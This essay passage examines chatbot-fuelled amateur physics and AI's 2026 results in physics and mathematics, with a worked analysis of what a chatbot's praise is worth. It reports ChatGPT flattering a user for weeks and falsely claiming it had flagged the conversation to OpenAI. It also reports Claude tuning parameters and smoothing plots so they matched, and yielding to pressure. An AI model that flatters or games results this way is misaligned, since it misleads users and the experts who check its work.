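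The conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT told Brooks he was creating a new framework. According to Futurism, they named his idea that numbers interact with time "chronoarithmics". Five days in, according to the version of the *Times* article in DT Next, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich. Lawrence told him the idea could have valuable applications. Brooks came to believe chronoarithmics could break encryption and power a levitation beam, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies to warn them.

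Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion more than 50 times. When he once asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." The exchange lasted about 300 hours over three weeks, while his health and work suffered. It ended when he consulted another chatbot, Google's Gemini, whose answer helped him see that the discovery wasn't real. Nolan (2025), writing for Fortune China, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI.

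Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, dates the start to 6 May, about a week after OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering update, so withdrawing it had not solved the problem. Brooks is now suing OpenAI. His experience shows that someone can ask for criticism again and again and still not get any. It can't show how often this happens, and most people who talk to chatbots about physics will come to no harm. Gemini's help was useful, but Brooks was also lucky to get it, given how many false theorems a version of Gemini "proved" in BrokenMath.

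### What praise is worth

A chatbot's praise should barely raise anyone's hopes for a theory if the chatbot praises unsound theories almost as often as sound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one amateur theory in 10,000 is sound, and that a chatbot calls 95% of the sound theories and 90% of the unsound ones promising. Out of a million theories, it would praise 95 of the 100 sound ones and 899,910 of the 999,900 unsound ones. The chance that a praised theory is sound would therefore be 95 out of 900,005, or about 0.0106%, compared with 0.0100% before the praise.

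A stricter critic changes this only by turning away far more of the unsound theories:

| Sound theories praised | Unsound theories praised | Chance that a praised theory is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.0106% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.095% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.94% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 49% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 83% |

The critic in the last row rejects half of all sound theories, but its approval is much stronger evidence that a theory is sound than approval from any other critic in the table. Even if a critic approves only one in a hundred unsound theories, the odds against an approved theory being sound are still worse than 100 to 1.

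The flattering chatbot's criticism is more informative than its praise. It fails to praise 5% of sound theories and 10% of unsound ones, so when it doesn't praise a theory, the odds that the theory is sound fall by half.

The BrokenMath results allow a rough comparison with a real model. Suppose GPT-5 had offered a proof of every true statement as well as 29% of the false ones. An offered proof would then multiply the odds that a statement is true by 1 ÷ 0.29, or about 3.4. If amateur theories behaved like competition problems, which is doubtful, an offered proof would raise a theory's chance of being true from 1 in 10,000 to about 3.4 in 10,000.

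Repeated reassurance adds little evidence that a theory is sound. If Brooks had asked 50 separate critics, each as flattering as the invented chatbot, and all had approved, the chance that his theory was sound would have risen from 0.01% to only about 0.15%. His 50 answers were weaker evidence than that because they came from the same chatbot in one long conversation.

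## Does the criticism hold now that AI produces scientific results?

The mockery of Kalanick in 2025 mixed together three claims:

- An amateur cannot judge a chatbot's physics.
- The conversations that amateurs had with chatbots in 2025 contained no new physics.
- Language models cannot make discoveries.

Collier made the claim about amateurs when she discussed people who think a chatbot has spared them from learning calculus. She also implied that these people are fooling themselves, which is close to the claim about their conversations. There is no record of her claiming that language models can never discover anything. Gizmodo did claim this, and Siegel came close when he argued that this kind of model cannot learn a physical law. Results from 2026 refute the claim about discoveries but leave the claim about amateurs mostly intact.

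### What AI can now calculate

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while someone from a neighbouring field would need much longer. It tested AI agents, which are language models that can also run programs and search the web, on these problems without hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right for a total of $116, or about $2.30 per problem. Without web search, it still got 46 right.

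At first the researchers marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found that Astra was right in each case and that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors.

One problem is to calculate the Page time of a kind of black hole in four dimensions, roughly the moment when information that fell in starts to come out again. A published paper contains a similar calculation in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got the wrong answer.

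Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because solving them means extending a known result with known techniques. They had advised contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it. They point out that a calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and decided which question to answer with it. A vibe physicist wants help with those earlier stages, which the test does not cover.

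The one problem Astra missed was a little closer to them. Solving it meant finding an equation that would produce a given curve, much as a physicist might look for a law behind some data. No other model solved it either. But the solution depended partly on a play on words, so these failures are weak evidence about whether models can find laws.

### What $1,000 buys a theorist

Matt von Hippel, the former physicist and now science writer behind 4gravitons, doubted in 2025 that AI was ready for vibe physics. In 2026 he judged that an OpenAI model had contributed about as much to a physics paper as an unusually bright student could in several months. That August he asked for something harder from his old field, scattering amplitudes, the formulas that predict what happens when particles collide.

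Physicists improve these formulas by adding corrections called loops, and each one takes far more work than the last. The physicist Lance Dixon and his collaborators had taken one six-particle amplitude from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Von Hippel's challenge was to reach nine with the computing power an academic can afford. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted a problem whose difficulty lay in the computation, since nobody can tell beforehand how hard it will be to find a new idea.

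Anthropic's physicists met the challenge within a month. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026) reports that they gave a publicly available version of Claude a one-sentence description of the problem and then asked only for progress reports every few hours. Claude used known physical laws to rule out candidate formulas until only the right one remained. It did the calculation by two independent routes, each costing $1,000 to $2,000, and the results agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Dixon then verified the result independently.

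In 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), the price impressed von Hippel more than the physics did. He had expected the problem to need a new technique, but the existing recipe was enough, and another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Anthropic paid him for the guest post and he had not seen Claude's logs, though he pointed out that anyone can test a public model on similar problems. He concluded that about $1,000 now buys "a significant next step in an ongoing research program". His rule of thumb is that if you can't solve a problem but think someone from another field, or a better programmer, could, then AI can probably solve it.

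Nobody knew the nine-loop formula before, so finding it was a modest discovery. Anyone who still says that language models cannot make discoveries must mean larger discoveries, such as a new theory of nature.

### An expert at the controls

The most detailed account of the errors is in *vibe physics*, by Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard professor who works on quantum field theory. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he used Claude Opus 4.5 to write a paper on the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. The usual approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and Schwartz wanted to fix the prediction there. He chose a calculation he was confident he could do himself, and allowed himself only to type instructions.

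After three days Claude had written a 20-page draft. It looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match. For one plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty that made the error band too wide and then smoothed the curve. When Schwartz asked it to verify its formulas, it wrote documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

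The worst mistake was in the formula that all the later results depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without changing it. Schwartz missed this at first, then needed hours to confirm it was the problem. Once he told Claude which part was wrong, it derived the correct formula. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught many errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

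Even so, Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken three to five months without AI. He is now so enthusiastic about AI that he showed early-career physicists a slide reading "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not" (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*).

Schwartz's account is the best evidence for Collier's point about amateurs. The draft had everything an amateur could look for, including equations, references and plots that agreed with a simulation. An amateur would have had no reason to suspect the central formula was wrong, since Schwartz, a Harvard professor, missed the error on his first reading. He also found that if he pressed Claude on a question for long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want, even if it couldn't justify that answer. Kalanick's chatbot may have given in to him for the same reason.

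The account also makes it very unlikely that Kalanick was near a breakthrough. Schwartz began by giving the leading models of December 2025 a single prompt that specified the whole calculation, and they all failed. Kalanick had been using an older model and mentioned no calculation. Agents were much better by October 2026, but Chandra and colleagues wrote then that agents had still not achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Nobody can rule out a good idea somewhere in the millions of conversations people had with chatbots in 2025. Physicists themselves did benefit from chatbots that year, and Schwartz mentions a paper by Steve Hsu in which AI played a central part.

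### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI has produced far more new results in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) put the number of problems OpenAI had tried at about 4,000. By those figures, the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

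About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-written code needs some tests before it can be trusted, and that in many cases nobody has yet done them systematically for OpenAI's release. Lean itself had a bug that affected its reliability, and a model rewarded for passing the checker may find a way to cheat.

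A simpler problem is that the code may prove something other than the paper's main theorem. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) picked out a passage of the post saying that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Xena adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. For the other 250 or so, a mathematician can compare the statement in the code with the one in the paper, which is far less work than checking the proof by hand.

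OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. Nobody could have read the rest of the 722 manuscripts in a day, so three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is very low.

### A fixed question and an independent check

Like Kalanick, the people at OpenAI typed a request into a language model and read what came back. But mathematicians had already written down exactly what they wanted someone to prove or disprove, so the model could not succeed by answering a different question. Where there was a formal proof, its validity didn't depend on anyone's impression of it, because Lean rejects a proof with a missing step even if the user insists it is right.

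The physics results also had such checks, which a flattered amateur lacks. In TheoPhysEval, each agent had to produce a number it could not easily guess. Two routes to the nine-loop result had to agree, and 4 gravitons notes that Anthropic "happened to pick a challenge that was particularly easy to verify". Schwartz's check was weaker, because it relied on his own judgment, but he applied standard tests that a wrong formula would probably fail.

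This also means that an amateur can sometimes do without expertise. Chandra and colleagues mention that people with no formal mathematical training have prompted agents that solved open problems, and cite a counterexample to a conjecture in number theory. Counterexamples suit amateurs because a calculation can often show whether one works, however little the finder understands. Collier's point about amateurs is still right in such a case, but it no longer matters, because others can check the result without trusting the amateur.

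The division extends beyond physics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Physicists' reports are consistent with this. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents to suggest new problems, the agents focused on details that a person might find uninteresting. Schwartz thinks the models are creative enough but lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

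Models may not stay bad at originality. On 4 gravitons, von Hippel suggests that they are bad at it because scientists don't write down how they get their ideas. Papers present the finished argument and leave out the false starts, so models have little to learn from. If that's the reason, records of scientists correcting their AI assistants could gradually supply what is missing. He also warns against assuming that AI has reached its limit, and says that anyone who believes there is a limit should argue for it.

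### How much of physics can have such a check?

A theory in physics has to be both consistent and true of the world. Computers are most useful for checking consistency. Dixon could verify the nine-loop formula without an experiment because it follows from a simplified theory that physicists use to test their methods and that does not describe real particles. Schwartz's paper, by contrast, makes predictions about real collisions, and he says a follow-up project is comparing those predictions with data.

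A measurement can be as strict a check as Lean if the prediction is precise. Suppose a wrong theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the first four digits of a measurement right. If an amateur theory starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sound, as in the earlier example, a correct four-digit prediction raises that to about 50%. Eight correct digits, which a wrong theory would have a 1 in 100 million chance of getting, raise it to about 99.99%. But this only works if nobody adjusts the theory to fit the measurement. Some of the plots in Schwartz's draft matched because Claude had changed parameters until they did, so those matches were worthless as evidence.

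Measurements also take time and equipment. Schwartz points out that Claude can't find out whether the San Andreas fault is growing just by computing, and that a lot of experimental physics involves things like reaching into a cramped vacuum chamber to tighten a flange by feel. Kalanick wanted to connect a real lab to the model. People are building AI-powered labs, but von Hippel leaves it to experimental scientists to judge their potential.

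Testing quantum gravity by experiment may not be possible for now, because its effects should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider. Von Hippel argues on 4 gravitons that the problem is about "which bullets you're willing to bite", meaning which unwelcome consequences of a theory to accept, and that technical skill won't settle it. He thinks that if AI ever settles it, it will do so partly by being extraordinarily persuasive. That is alarming in a field where people already mistake persuasive replies for discoveries.

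So vibe physics is most tempting where the checks are weakest, but the people doing it could still use the checks that exist. A new theory has to reproduce the results of old experiments, and an amateur who thinks empty space is a fluid can now ask an AI agent to calculate the drag it would cause. If the question is precise enough, the answer will probably be right, and it should rule out most such theories in an afternoon. But many of them are too vague to give a number, and a chatbot that fills in the missing details may end up testing a different theory from the amateur's.

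### The Hodge conjecture in 2025 and 2026

The Hodge conjecture shows how similar good and bad AI work can look. It says that certain features of shapes described by polynomial equations, which mathematicians can detect indirectly, always come from smaller shapes inside them that polynomial equations also describe. The conjecture is a Millennium Prize problem, worth a million dollars, and it attracted the worthless AI-written papers that Daniel Litt noticed in 2025.

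OpenAI's model worked on the same conjecture a year later. *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, one of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, was about a special case for a family of eight-dimensional shapes. During the day it was online, a reader without training in geometry could not have told it from a correct paper and could judge it by little except OpenAI's reputation.

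But the manuscript made a specific claim about a specific case, so a single wrong sign was enough to invalidate it, and OpenAI took it down along with the two others. Unlike a crackpot, OpenAI responded to correction, which matters more than the fact that a machine wrote the paper. The full conjecture was still open in late November, though a Yam News report on the status of the Millennium Prize problems (November 2026) credited OpenAI with partial results on it.

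### Who checks the papers?

Writing a paper with AI now takes much less work than checking one. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, a run of GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting on average cost $27 and took about an hour and three-quarters. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that one formula was wrong, in a paper whose subject he knew well. A referee may know the subject less well and has less reason to persist.

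Fewer people may also be able to do the checking. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, but now make sense only as exercises. 4 gravitons argues that using AI for physics still requires the skill to check its output, but teaches that skill much less well than programming or calculating does. Students who let an agent do their first projects may never learn enough to catch its mistakes as referees.

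arXiv, the server where physicists and mathematicians post papers before journals review them, has started rationing submissions. Its new limit made the news in the same week as OpenAI's manuscripts, and both appear in the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Since 1 October 2026 each person may submit two papers a month. arXiv's own announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), calls this a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

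OpenAI had put its manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the rules for revising and citing them. Under arXiv's limit, one person would need 30 years to submit all 722 manuscripts.

The limit should stop the most prolific chatbot users from overwhelming the moderators, but it applies whether or not anyone has checked a paper. A careful physicist with three finished papers has to hold one back, while someone with one worthless theory a month can still submit it. The limit also did not reduce total submissions at first. Times Higher Education (November 2026), in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, reported 42,152 submissions for October, a record at the time.
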